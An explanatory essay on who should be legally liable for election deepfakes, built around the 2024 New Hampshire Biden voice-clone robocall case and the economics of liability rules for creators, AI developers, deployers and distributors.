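# Who should answer for election deepfakes: creators, AI developers, deployers or distributors

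## Who makes, supplies and spreads an election deepfake

An election deepfake is a realistic image, audio clip or video, made or altered with AI, that falsely depicts what a candidate or official said or did, or what happened at an election event. Generative AI models (programs that produce text, images, sound or video on request) imitate faces and voices cheaply, so anyone with a modest budget can now order a deepfake. Lawmakers, regulators and courts have to decide who should answer for deepfakes. This is difficult because several people or companies are usually involved in making and spreading each one. The person who meant to deceive may have no money or be impossible to find, while the companies that supplied the tool and distributed the deepfake are easy to find but may not have known what they were helping with.

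The creator is the person or campaign that orders or makes a particular deepfake. The developer is the company or group that trains and releases a generative model. The deployer offers a model to users as an app or service. The deployer is often the developer, but it can also be a company that builds on someone else's model. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" differently, for whoever uses an AI system professionally. The distributor is the platform, broadcaster or phone carrier that carries the deepfake to its audience. Some proposals would also give developers and deployers an upstream duty, which applies before anyone spreads a fake, such as refusing certain requests or marking the model's output.

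In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall, an automated call that plays a recording, that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. It is the best documented case of an election deepfake in which regulators, prosecutors and voters took action against several of those who made, supplied or spread it.

### The New Hampshire robocall

Most of what the public knows about that weekend comes from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator for telephone and broadcasting, pieced together from emails, texts and subpoena responses. Steve Kramer, a political consultant with decades of campaign experience, started on Friday, January 19, by asking Voice Broadcasting Corp., a firm that phones people and plays them a message, to send a robocall to about 25,000 numbers on Sunday night.

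At 8:57 on Saturday morning, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. At 10:13 the magician sent back two versions of the audio, which he had made with software on the website of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 over Venmo. The recording used one of Biden's favorite words, "malarkey", and told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both Tuesday's primary and the November election.

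Kramer also wanted a caller ID that New Hampshire Democrats would trust. Biden's name was not on the primary ballot, and a local committee was urging people to write it in. Kramer found the phone number of the committee's treasurer in its federal filings and told Voice Broadcasting to display that number on the calls. (Displaying a false number is called spoofing.) The FCC withheld the treasurer's name, but Fortune (2024) identified her as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

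On Sunday evening Voice Broadcasting placed the calls using equipment from Life Corp., a company under the same ownership. By 7:12 p.m. it had placed 9,581. Life Corp. passed the calls to carriers, which put them onto the public phone network. One carrier, Lingo Telecom, originated 3,978, and the other 5,603 presumably went through other carriers.

Sullivan's phone began to ring while the calls were still going out, and she reported them to the state attorney general's office the next morning. Kramer, meanwhile, told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call, but an industry consortium that traces suspicious calls from carrier to carrier identified Lingo, and Lingo then identified Life. Seventeen days after the calls, on February 7, Life named Kramer as its client in response to a subpoena. The magician went public on February 23, and Kramer admitted his part three days later.

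### What each party knew, and what it could have stopped

Kramer knew what he was doing and would have lost nothing by not doing it. He wrote the script, picked the voters and chose the caller ID. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he said at trial he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI in campaigns: "This is going to be my one good deed this year." He was also working at the time for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden in the primary, though he said the Phillips campaign knew nothing of the calls. Even if he wanted regulators to learn something, he also wanted the people who answered the phone to believe a falsehood about voting. The FCC did not accept that a public-spirited motive excused him.

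The magician's position is less clear. Kramer said in a podcast interview that the magician had no idea how he would use the recording. That does not entirely fit with Kramer's own email, which attached the script and mentioned "launching around 6pm on Sunday". Anyone who read both would know that an imitation of the president was about to tell people something about a primary. The magician may still not have known about the phone calls or the borrowed caller ID. He could have turned down the $150, and Kramer would then have needed another helper or an hour to learn the software himself.

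ElevenLabs was both the deployer and the developer, since the voice engine was its own. Nothing in the FCC's account indicates that any employee knew of the request, and probably none did, since such a service turns text into speech automatically. The company could have refused the request. A filter that blocks imitations of a sitting president, or flags text that gives voting instructions in a politician's voice, costs some money to build but very little to run on each request. The larger burden falls on other users, because the same filter would block a satirist, or a campaign with permission to clone its own candidate. Refusing or removing lawful speech to avoid liability is known as over-blocking, and it is a risk of every proposal for an upstream duty.

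Kramer said in the same interview that the calling company, Voice Broadcasting, did not know what he was doing. But Voice Broadcasting had the audio file from Saturday, a spreadsheet whose title described New Hampshire Democratic voters, and an instruction to display a particular number. With Kramer's permission, it also added a closing sentence to the message telling people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted to be removed from the list. It is unclear whether anyone there listened to the whole recording, which would have taken under a minute. A single call to the number would have shown that its owner had not agreed to any of this. No other company in the chain had the finished fake, the target list and the false caller ID at the same time, so Voice Broadcasting was arguably the company that could have stopped the scheme most easily.

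Lingo's part involves STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards that American carriers use to vouch for caller ID. The carrier that originates a call attaches an encrypted signature with one of three grades. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), an A means that the carrier put the call onto the network, can identify the customer, and has verified that the customer is associated with the displayed number. A B means that it knows the customer but has not verified the number. A C means that it has no relationship with whoever originated the call. Carriers further down the line use the grade, along with other information, to decide whether to block a call or flag it as suspicious.

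Lingo gave its calls an A grade, all 3,978 of them according to CyberScoop. The FCC said it did so "without making any effort to verify the accuracy of the information". Lingo probably never heard the message, and it told Fortune that it had no involvement in producing the calls and had followed all applicable rules and industry standards. It failed more narrowly, by vouching for a phone number it had not checked. An accurate grade would not have stopped the calls by itself, but it would have made other carriers more likely to block them.

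Lingo's later settlement shows roughly what checking would have involved. According to the National Law Review's summary, Lingo must confirm each customer's identity and line of business from independent records, and it may give the top grade, an A, only to calls from numbers it assigned to the caller. The second rule alone would have denied an A to all of Kramer's calls. Such checks are attractive because a phone company can make them without listening to political speech or judging what is true or what is a joke.

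### What each party faced

Lingo settled first. In May 2024 the FCC proposed fining it $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls behind the charge. On August 21, 2024, the company agreed to pay $1 million and adopt the new checks. The law firm Michalsons noted that Lingo could pay in four instalments within a year.

Simington (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, supported the FCC's proposed fine against Lingo but objected to the agency's reasoning. Lingo had relied on a one-page form in which Life promised that its numbers were in order. Simington conceded that this was lax, but said the FCC had never required more and that Lingo "probably complied with industry standards". He thought the agency was inventing a standard while punishing Lingo for missing it, which left every other carrier to guess what the standard was. He has a point about the process, though a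 carrier probably shouldn't need a rulemaking to know that "verified" means someone checked.

Kramer's federal fine was larger, at $6 million. Investigators verified 3,000 of the 9,581 calls, applied a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful. The legal maximum was $14,067 per call. The FCC proposed the fine in May 2024 and made it final on September 26, with Simington dissenting. Jessica Rosenworcel, the agency's chair at the time, warned that it would find anyone who copied him and make them pay.

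They found him. Insurance Journal reported that he was refusing to pay as of December 2025, and nobody appears to have reported a payment or a collection suit since.

Kramer risks less by refusing to pay than the size of the fine suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that on June 4, 2026, in a case about fines on mobile carriers, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of fines because the fines do not bind anyone by themselves. If the recipient does nothing, the Justice Department has to sue within five years of the order and win a trial in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. The defendant can choose to have a jury. Until the government wins, no interest accrues and there is no penalty for not paying. The Justice Department has until the end of September 2029 to sue Kramer.

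New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanor. Kramer counts 22 charges, and a conviction could have meant decades in prison. Part of his defense was that there had been no real election to suppress. He called the vote a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional place in the calendar and the state had gone ahead anyway. Although he admitted on the stand that he had arranged the calls, a Belknap County jury acquitted him of everything on June 13, 2025, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. A general verdict of not guilty comes without reasons, so it is unknown whether the jurors accepted the straw-poll argument, believed he had meant to do good, or doubted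 something else.

The plaintiffs in the civil suit fared better, at least formally. In March 2024 the League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that promotes voting, joined its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call in suing Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo. They relied on the federal Voting Rights Act, which forbids intimidating or coercing voters; the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice; and two New Hampshire laws about who must identify themselves in political calls.

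The companies fought the lawsuit at first, then agreed to end it. The League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) released Lingo from the case on March 26, 2025, without costs or fees to any party. Voice Broadcasting and Life signed a consent judgment that May. According to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025), they acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", promised not to intimidate voters themselves, and agreed to a compliance plan to keep such messages off their systems. Each side paid its own legal costs.

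Kramer never appeared, so the court treated the factual allegations against him as admitted. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), by Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc, found him liable on all four claims. He was liable for calls he had not dialed himself because the firms that dialed them acted on his instructions. His acquittal did not help him, because the civil claims rested on different statutes and needed only a preponderance of the evidence. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the federal telephone law and $2,000 under the two state laws. The court tripled the sum because he had acted knowingly, bringing it to $7,500 each and $22,500 in all, which Kramer says he will not pay either. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) approved the recommendation on November 21, along with a nationwide ban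 on repeating the conduct.

The League of Women Voters called the ruling "a critical precedent", which seems generous. Nobody argued the other side at the end, and the court assumed without deciding that private citizens may sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, a point on which other courts disagree. An earlier ruling, made when Voice Broadcasting and Life were contesting the case, is more useful. In it, the court held that a deepfake robocall could plausibly count as an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters. The three individual plaintiffs had all recognized the call as a fake, and they all voted.

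None of these cases targeted ElevenLabs. The FCC brought its two enforcement cases against Kramer and Lingo, and the state prosecuted Kramer. *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, a page by Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs, lists only Kramer and the three phone companies as defendants, not the magician. Part of the reason is surely that the laws involved were about telephones. The FCC's penalties concerned caller ID, which a voice-cloning website doesn't handle.

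The telephone rules could change. On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the agency to let political callers ring cellphones without prior consent, including with AI voices. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) warned that approval could spread deepfakes of recognizable voices. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

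### The legal ideas behind the dispute

People harmed by someone's carelessness ordinarily seek compensation by suing for negligence. A person is negligent if they owe others a duty of care (an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm), fail to take those precautions, and so cause the harm. The FCC's case against Lingo concerned a breach of FCC rules rather than negligence, but the dispute with Simington was over how much checking is reasonable and who decides, questions that also arise in negligence cases.

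Secondary liability is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits directly. A supplier can incur it by providing a tool while encouraging its unlawful use (inducement) or by knowingly and substantially helping the wrongdoer (aiding and abetting). The court held Kramer responsible for the acts of firms that took his orders. A claim against ElevenLabs would be harder to make, because it would hold a supplier responsible for the wrongdoer's acts when the supplier gave no orders and probably knew nothing about them.

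Section 230 is a 1996 US statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason Americans rarely sue social networks over users' posts. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers what an AI generator produces at a user's request.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much false political speech. The government may punish fraud and defamation, but a law that restricts political speech because of its content generally has to pass strict scrutiny, which means it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most such laws fail that test. The FCC largely avoided this problem in New Hampshire because a caller ID violation does not depend on the content of the call, although the agency used the content as evidence of Kramer's intent.

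If Kramer had posted the same audio on a social network, there would have been no caller ID to falsify, no carrier to grade the call and no telephone consent rule to break. The Voting Rights Act claim might have survived, along with claims under any state law specific to deepfakes.

### When one company plays several roles, or nobody plays one

In New Hampshire the roles were spread over separate companies, each of which saw part of the scheme, but often one company fills several roles. Meta and X both run social networks and offer image generators. Tech Brew's *Who should be responsible for stopping political deepfakes?* compared some of these tools in October 2024, shortly before the US presidential election. Meta's chatbot answered a request for a presidential debate with a clunky cartoon, while X's Grok readily produced near-photographic images of both candidates. The products have changed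 a great deal since, but both companies still run a social network and offer an image generator.

A company that runs both the image generator and the platform where the image is shared sees the request, the account behind it, the finished image and every later share. It can refuse the request, mark the file when creating it, check for that mark when somebody uploads the file, and take the post down. It also can't say, as each company in the Kramer case could, that the incriminating part happened elsewhere. Its legal position is less clear, because it may have one kind of protection as a host of other people's posts and a different kind, or none, as the maker of the image.

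Renting out a model divides information and control between its developer and the company that deploys it. Suppose a developer sells access to its voice model and a small company builds an app on it. The developer may see the text of each request without knowing who typed it. The app company knows its customer but cannot retrain the model. If a law requires "the AI company" to prevent election deepfakes without specifying which company it means, each can blame the other.

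Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces, and run the model outside the developer's control. When a deepfake's creator does this, there is no separate deployer, no account to suspend and no company log to subpoena. A user with some skill can also remove a filter or watermarking step, or retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests. The developer's last good opportunity to prevent misuse comes before release, when it chooses the training data and decides whether to publish the parameters. Tech Brew reported a standing objection to developer liability, which is that open-source developers do not ultimately control who uses their software.

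If the magician had used an open-weight voice model on his laptop, ElevenLabs would not have been involved, and a law requiring hosted services to refuse such requests would have had no effect on him. Voice Broadcasting and Lingo would still have had the same recording, the same borrowed phone number and the same chance to check it. However a fake message is made, a faker who wants thousands of people to hear it quickly still needs someone to deliver it.

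### How far one case reaches

The New Hampshire proceedings did not divide responsibility very closely according to blame. The company furthest from the recording agreed to pay $1 million, while the man who planned everything has, as far as anyone has reported, paid nothing. The firms that held and edited the recording signed a promise about their future conduct.

The FCC's leverage over each party explains this better than their relative fault. Lingo needs the FCC's goodwill and needs other carriers to accept its calls. On February 6, 2024, the FCC announced that if Lingo did not deal with the illegal traffic within 48 hours, every other carrier in the country could refuse all of its calls without liability. Few phone companies could survive that for long. Kramer had no license or network, and he apparently cared little about his reputation. Whether it makes sense to pursue only people like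 him depends on incentives, which economists have studied in other settings.

The case provides almost no evidence about deterrence. New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, said that the FCC's fine would send "a strong deterrent signal", but he said so before the acquittal and the refusals to pay, and nobody can count the consultants who considered a similar call and decided against it. Kramer himself was unmoved, and the court banned him from repeating the scheme partly because it thought, from his attitude, that he would probably do it again.

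He was also not a typical culprit. He lived in the United States, organized everything by email, used a network with a working system for tracing calls, and then talked to reporters. Veronica Torres, a lawyer at the identity verification company Jumio, told Tech Brew that the producer of a deepfake should bear the most fault but may not be easy to identify. If the calls had come from an anonymous account abroad, investigators would have had much less evidence, and perhaps only the companies to pursue. Simington supposed in 2024 that every voice provider in the country was taking note of the Lingo case. He may have been right, but the case doesn't show whether any other carrier went on to check its customers' phone numbers.

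## What the economics of liability predicts for each allocation

Economists judge a liability rule mainly by how people behave when they expect to pay under it. They developed the theory for accidents, hoping that someone who will have to pay for a harm will try to prevent it. For election deepfakes, the theory predicts fairly clearly what creators, developers and distributors would do under each rule, but it is less clear about which rule to choose.

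### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor and later a federal judge, supplied the starting point around 1970 when he proposed putting the cost of an accident on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party will then prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less than the harm itself. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) turned the idea into a test for strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm it causes even if it was not at fault. The judge has to decide only which party was better placed to judge whether a precaution was worthwhile and to act on that judgment. Calabresi and Hirschoff compared their reasoning to the argument for making hospitals and blood banks pay whenever a transfusion gives a patient hepatitis, since the hospital can choose where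 the blood comes from and the patient can't.

Under negligence, the court itself weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand gave the usual formula in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that drifted loose from a pier and sank. According to Casebriefs' summary, the employee who was supposed to watch the barge had gone ashore. Hand called the burden of a precaution B, the probability of the accident P and the size of the loss L. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. For example, it would be negligent to skip a $100 precaution that would have removed a 1% chance of losing $50,000, because the expected loss was $500. Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so the burden should be compared with the expected harm that the precaution prevents.

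The creator of a deepfake is nearly always the cheapest cost avoider, because refraining from deception costs nothing. But liability changes the creator's behavior only if he expects to pay.

### A creator who cannot pay

Suppose a creator owns $20,000 and causes $200,000 of harm, and investigators catch one such creator in ten. A court can collect at most $20,000 from him if he is caught, so he expects to pay at most $2,000 and will still make a deepfake that is worth $3,000 to him.

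Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the general case. Someone who spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing a loss L, which falls as x rises. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible, which happens when one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. An injurer who is indifferent to risk and whose assets y are smaller than L minimizes x + p(x)y instead, because he cannot lose more than he owns. Someone with $30,000 therefore takes no more care to avoid a liability of $100,000 than one of $30,000.

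Shavell proved that under strict liability, people who can't pay in full for the harm they cause take less care the poorer they are, and below some level of wealth they take none. They also take up risky activities they should avoid. For a creator who means to deceive, only the decision to make the deepfake matters, because there is no careful way to deceive.

The hypothetical creator escapes partly because he is poor and partly because he is hard to catch. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan objected in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists had treated these as the same problem. They need different remedies. If investigators catch a rich creator one time in ten, a court can restore the incentive by multiplying the damages by ten. That doesn't work on a creator who has only $20,000, because he loses the same amount whether the judgment is for $200,000 or $2 million. Kramer, for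 example, is refusing to pay sums that the FCC and a court had already increased.

Shavell considered several remedies. The threat of prison can deter people with no money to lose, but imprisonment is expensive and a jury may acquit, as one did in New Hampshire. Governments can also require people to buy liability insurance or own a minimum amount of assets before they engage in a risky activity. Insurance improves care only if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that both requirements can keep out people with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. A small company offering a voice-cloning app might apply for a policy, but an anonymous deceiver will not.

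Another remedy is to extend liability to someone who has a relationship with the injurer. According to Shavell, this party must have its own assets at stake and be able to control what the injurer does.

### Making the developer or deployer pay

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied one version of this remedy, gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by "withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers". An accountant can do this by refusing to sign off on a client's books, and a deployer by refusing to generate a candidate's voice. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, argued for holding developers liable, partly on the grounds that creators usually cannot pay and Section 230 shields platforms.

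Kraakman (1998) explained in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that when misconduct is intentional, the success of gatekeeper liability depends heavily on how easily wrongdoers can get around an honest gatekeeper. This matters a great deal for election deepfakes, because someone refused by a hosted generator can download an open-weight model.

An invented example shows how liability would affect a developer that also runs its own service. Suppose its generator receives 1,000,000 requests naming politicians. Of these, 1,000 are deceptive, and each leads to a deepfake that does $200 of harm. The other 999,000 are lawful, such as requests for satire or a campaign's own advertising, and each is worth $2 to the people who make and see the result. A filter costs $50,000, stops 60% of the deceptive requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the lawful ones.

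The filter stops 600 deepfakes, which prevents $120,000 of harm. It also refuses 49,950 lawful requests, which destroys $99,900 of value. The filter itself costs $50,000, so society is $29,900 worse off with it than without it.

A developer that is liable for all the harm would install the filter anyway. It would avoid the same $120,000 in harm, which it would otherwise owe as damages, and pay the same $50,000. But most of the lost lawful value falls on its users and their audiences. If the developer bears a tenth of that loss, perhaps through canceled subscriptions, over-blocking costs it only $9,990. It then gains $60,010 by installing the filter, even though the filter makes society poorer overall.

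If only the creator is liable, the developer makes the opposite mistake. The filter costs it $59,990 and saves it nothing in damages, so it has no financial reason to install it, however harmful the deepfakes are. At $1,000 of harm per deepfake, the developer would leave out a filter that would gain society $450,100.

The result changes again if half of the 600 refused deceivers move to an open-weight model and do the same harm with it. The filter then prevents only 300 deepfakes.

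| Harm per deepfake | Refused deceivers who switch | Society's gain from the filter | Fully liable developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | None | −$29,900 | $60,010 |
| $200 | Half | −$89,900 | $60,010 |
| $1,000 | None | $450,100 | $540,010 |
| $1,000 | Half | $150,100 | $540,010 |

Under developer liability, a developer gains as much when a deepfake's creator switches to another company's model as when the deepfake is never made, because it pays only for deepfakes made with its own model.

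Society gains from this filter only if each deepfake does more than about $250 of harm, or about $500 if half the deceivers switch. A fully liable developer gains once the harm exceeds about $100. Between that figure and society's threshold, the developer over-blocks because other people bear most of the filter's cost.

The developer could also refuse every request that names a politician. Suppose this block is free and lets nothing through. With $1,000 of harm per deepfake, the developer avoids $1,000,000 in damages and loses $199,800 of business, for a net gain of $800,200, compared with $540,010 from the filter. Society loses $998,000. In this example, the developer prefers the total block once the harm exceeds about $350 per deepfake.

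Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, bases much of his case for negligence over strict liability on this gap between a model's value to the public and what its developer earns from it (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He argues that a court applying negligence can count the public benefits when it decides what care was reasonable.

In the example, negligence does better than strict liability at both levels of harm, if the court gets the numbers right. If each deepfake does $1,000 of harm and nobody switches, the filter's full burden of $149,900 is less than the $600,000 of harm it prevents, so negligence requires the developer to install it. A developer that does so owes nothing for the 400 deepfakes that get through, so it has no reason to block every politician's name. If each deepfake does $200 of harm, the burden exceeds the $120,000 of harm prevented, and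 the filter is not required.

But the court has to include the lost lawful uses in B, and nobody in the courtroom represents the 49,950 people whose requests the filter would refuse. A judge who counts only the $50,000 cost will require the filter in both cases.

Negligence can also give a small company a better incentive than strict liability does. Under strict liability, an app with the same traffic but only $100,000 in assets, and $1,000 of harm per deepfake, would owe $1,000,000 without the filter and $400,000 with it. Either sum would bankrupt it, so it would have no financial reason to install the filter. Under negligence, it could spend $59,990 on the filter, including lost business, avoid liability and keep $40,010.

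Shavell found this advantage of negligence in his 1986 model, where care takes effort rather than money. The later paper *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reached the opposite ranking when care costs money, as a filter does. One reason the distinction matters is that when a nearly insolvent company pays for precautions, part of that money would otherwise have gone to its victims. Negligence works better for the small app, but it might not for companies with different assets and risks.

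The choice between developer and deployer may matter less than lawmakers expect. Kraakman's survey describes broad agreement that when two parties can both pay damages and can bargain easily, the law's choice between them has little effect on efficiency, because they can reallocate the cost by contract. A large developer can charge a large deployer more for the right to generate politicians' faces, or require it to cover any damages. This doesn't hold if the deployer can't pay damages, or if it downloaded an open-weight model without signing a contract with the developer.

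### Making the distributor pay

A distributor can act against a deepfake whatever tool produced it, so a creator cannot evade the distributor by switching to an open-weight model. The distributor can also see how far each deepfake is spreading and focus on the few that have an audience. But it can act only after somebody has made the deepfake, and people may already have seen it.

Liability would give platforms a strong reason to remove too much. Suppose someone complains about a post that earns the platform $5 in advertising. There is a 1% chance that it is a deceptive deepfake that would do $1,000 of harm, and a 99% chance that it is lawful and worth $50 to the people who post and read it. If the platform is liable for the harm, leaving the post up exposes it to $10 of expected damages for $5 of revenue, so it takes the post down. Removing the post prevents $10 of expected harm but destroys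 $49.50 of expected value. A campaign could therefore get its opponents' advertisements taken down just by complaining about them.

The platform could pay someone to examine the post first, but it would do so only if the review cost less than the revenue it hoped to keep, which is probably a few cents for most posts.

Phone carriers, by contrast, can check caller ID, as Lingo must now do, and block almost no lawful political speech, because satirists rarely need to use someone else's phone number. B is therefore small, even if the check catches only some deepfakes. The cheapest cost avoider may be the carrier for a robocall and someone else for a video on a social network, which would be a problem for a law that names a single responsible party for every deepfake.

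### Sharing the bill

Lawmakers could make the creator, developer and distributor liable together. If a victim may collect the whole sum from any of them, the companies with money will pay most of it, whatever their degree of fault. The creator with $20,000 still expects to lose at most $2,000 if investigators catch one in ten creators.

Suppose the developer and the platform each owe a fixed half of the damages. If each deepfake causes $200 of harm, the filter saves the developer $60,000 and costs it $59,990, so the developer has only a $10 incentive to install it. If the developer's fixed share were a third, it would not install the filter, which is the right result for society at this level of harm.

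Partial liability helps here because the developer bears only $59,990 of the filter's $149,900 cost, or about 40%. If it also pays 40% of the harm, it will install the filter exactly when society gains from it, assuming nobody switches. If half the refused deceivers switch, the right share falls to about 20%. No legislature could calculate such percentages in advance. Even at 40%, with $1,000 of harm per deepfake, the developer would gain slightly more from blocking every politician's name ($200,200) than from installing the filter ($180,010).

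Sharing liability can also lead each company to wait for the other to act. Suppose the platform could buy a detector that would catch the same 600 deepfakes as the developer's filter. Only one of these precautions is needed, and each company would prefer that the other pay for it. If they share the damages, a company that pays for a precaution also keeps only part of the savings, because the precaution reduces what both owe. They could agree on who does what, but a developer and a platform with no business relationship may never discuss it.

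### Damages afterwards, duties in advance and safe harbors

An upstream duty avoids some of this by telling each company what to do before anyone is harmed. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between such duties and damages afterwards:

- whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk
- whether the party could pay for the harm
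- whether it might escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

Creators are likely to escape suit and may be unable to pay, which weakens the case for relying on damages against them. Large developers can pay, but they might still escape suit, because a deepfake that slightly misleads each of 50,000 voters may leave none of them with a loss worth suing over. Damages also come late. The New Hampshire court approved its award against Kramer 22 months after the calls, and no award could have given a misled voter another chance to vote in that primary.

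The companies know more than a regulator does. A developer can measure how many lawful requests its filter refuses, while a regulator would have to demand the figures or guess. A regulator who wrongly assumed $1,000 of harm per deepfake in the example would force every generator in the country to use a filter that costs more than it saves. Also, once a company has met its duty, it pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has too little reason to consider whether to offer the service at all.

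Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. For deepfakes, a sensible combination might be a regulatory duty on every hosted service, including those with no assets, plus damages from companies that knew of a more serious risk and ignored it. The duty would have to be modest because the regulator knows so little.

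A safe harbor connects the two by protecting a company from damages if it has taken specified precautions. In the example with $1,000 of harm per deepfake, if installing the filter removed all liability, a developer would install it at a cost of $59,990 and have no reason to block every politician. But if another $20,000 could then raise the filter's success rate from 60% to 80% without refusing more lawful requests, the improvement would prevent a further $200,000 of harm, assuming nobody switched, and save the developer nothing.

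In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) found the same difficulty in a proposal to protect banks, lawyers and accountants who report suspicions about their clients. If the protection is broad, they have less reason to keep investigating after they report. If it is narrow, they must still do everything they did before and file the report as well. Reporting could even hurt them, because a bank that has reported a suspicion can hardly deny having had one. Tuch supported the proposal anyway, which seems reasonable, since the existing system had problems too. He noted that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to stop the wrongdoing, and a safe harbor that protects them for filing reports would encourage this.

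### Whether liability discourages testing

Ramakrishnan thinks damages have a drawback that Shavell's comparison leaves out, which is that they can give a company a financial reason not to test its model for dangerous behavior. The results may help plaintiffs prove that the model caused an injury, or that the company knew of the danger, which can justify punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive, but Ramakrishnan considers it more serious for frontier AI (the most advanced models) because the public relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

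One possible reply is strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was careless, so evidence of carelessness should hurt it less. Ramakrishnan answers that such evidence would still expose the company to punitive damages and lead juries to award more. Strict liability also makes proof of causation more damaging to the company, since the plaintiff has to prove little else. An open-weight model leaves no company logs showing who generated what, so the threat of damages could push a developer to release its model's weights even when that is the riskier choice. Under negligence, an unreasonably risky release would at least count against the developer.

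A developer that is liable for deepfakes also has a reason not to add provenance marks to its output unless the law requires them, because a watermark that identifies the generator would help a victim's lawyer work out whom to sue.

Another reply comes from the older literature on corporate crime. According to Kraakman's survey, the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994 that a firm may avoid monitoring its employees if what it learns can be used against it. Arlen and Kraakman later described several ways to counter this. Courts can refuse to admit a firm's internal audits as evidence, reduce the penalty to offset the added risk of detection that monitoring creates, or impose a separate penalty on firms that fail to monitor. These could all apply to developers that test their generators, though Kraakman cautioned that the more effective arrangements also cost more to administer.

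Lawsuits can also reveal information. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this, citing evidence that private suits have helped prompt car recalls and pointing to complaints against OpenAI that include specific allegations about rushed safety testing. His legislative suggestions include extra damages against developers that fail to investigate or disclose harms, and personal liability for executives who did not hire independent evaluators before a catastrophe. But he doubts that any such change would be enough and concludes that regulators must require developers to investigate.

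Ramakrishnan held a different view in 2024, when he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better way to govern AI. He now says that dangerous capabilities are emerging. He lists Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff as broadly agreeing with his present position and the law professor Gabriel Weil as disagreeing. Weil favors strict liability, partly because he thinks negligence law cannot cover harms that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it negligent to release a model that poses such risks at all.

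His argument is probably weaker for election deepfakes than for the catastrophes that mainly concern him, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It is already well known that generators can imitate politicians, and a journalist can test a public one in an afternoon. But outsiders cannot easily learn how many people try to make deceptive images, how many succeed and how many lawful requests the filter refuses. A court or regulator would need these numbers for the calculations above, and a developer that fears lawsuits may decide not to collect them.

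### The missing figure for harm

Even a candid developer could not supply the most important number, the harm per deepfake, because nobody has measured it well. In the example, the result changes from a loss to a gain somewhere between $200 and $1,000 of harm per deepfake.

In the New Hampshire case, two reasonable estimates of the harm could be far apart. Applying the FCC's base penalty of $1,000 per call to every call placed would put the harm from a single recording at almost $9.6 million. Counting only the votes that the three individual plaintiffs lost would give zero, since all three voted. The court's award to them started from sums fixed by statute, so it is not an estimate of harm.

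Even a reliable estimate of the average damage per deepfake could mislead. Suppose 999 deepfakes are harmless and one does $1,000,000 of damage. The average is $1,000, which makes the filter in the example look like an excellent investment. But the filter may mostly stop people who try once and give up, while the creator of the harmful deepfake rewords the request until it works or downloads another model. The filter would then prevent almost no harm, and the 49,950 lawful users it refuses would still lose $99,900.

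## Copyright cases on tools that others use to infringe

Nobody knows how much harm an average election deepfake does, so a court can't say with much confidence whether a filter would be worth its cost. Copyright law offers a way to avoid that calculation. For more than a century, copyright owners have sued the makers of tools that other people used for illegal copying. The Supreme Court now decides these cases mostly by what the toolmaker intended, rather than by how cheaply it could have prevented the copying.

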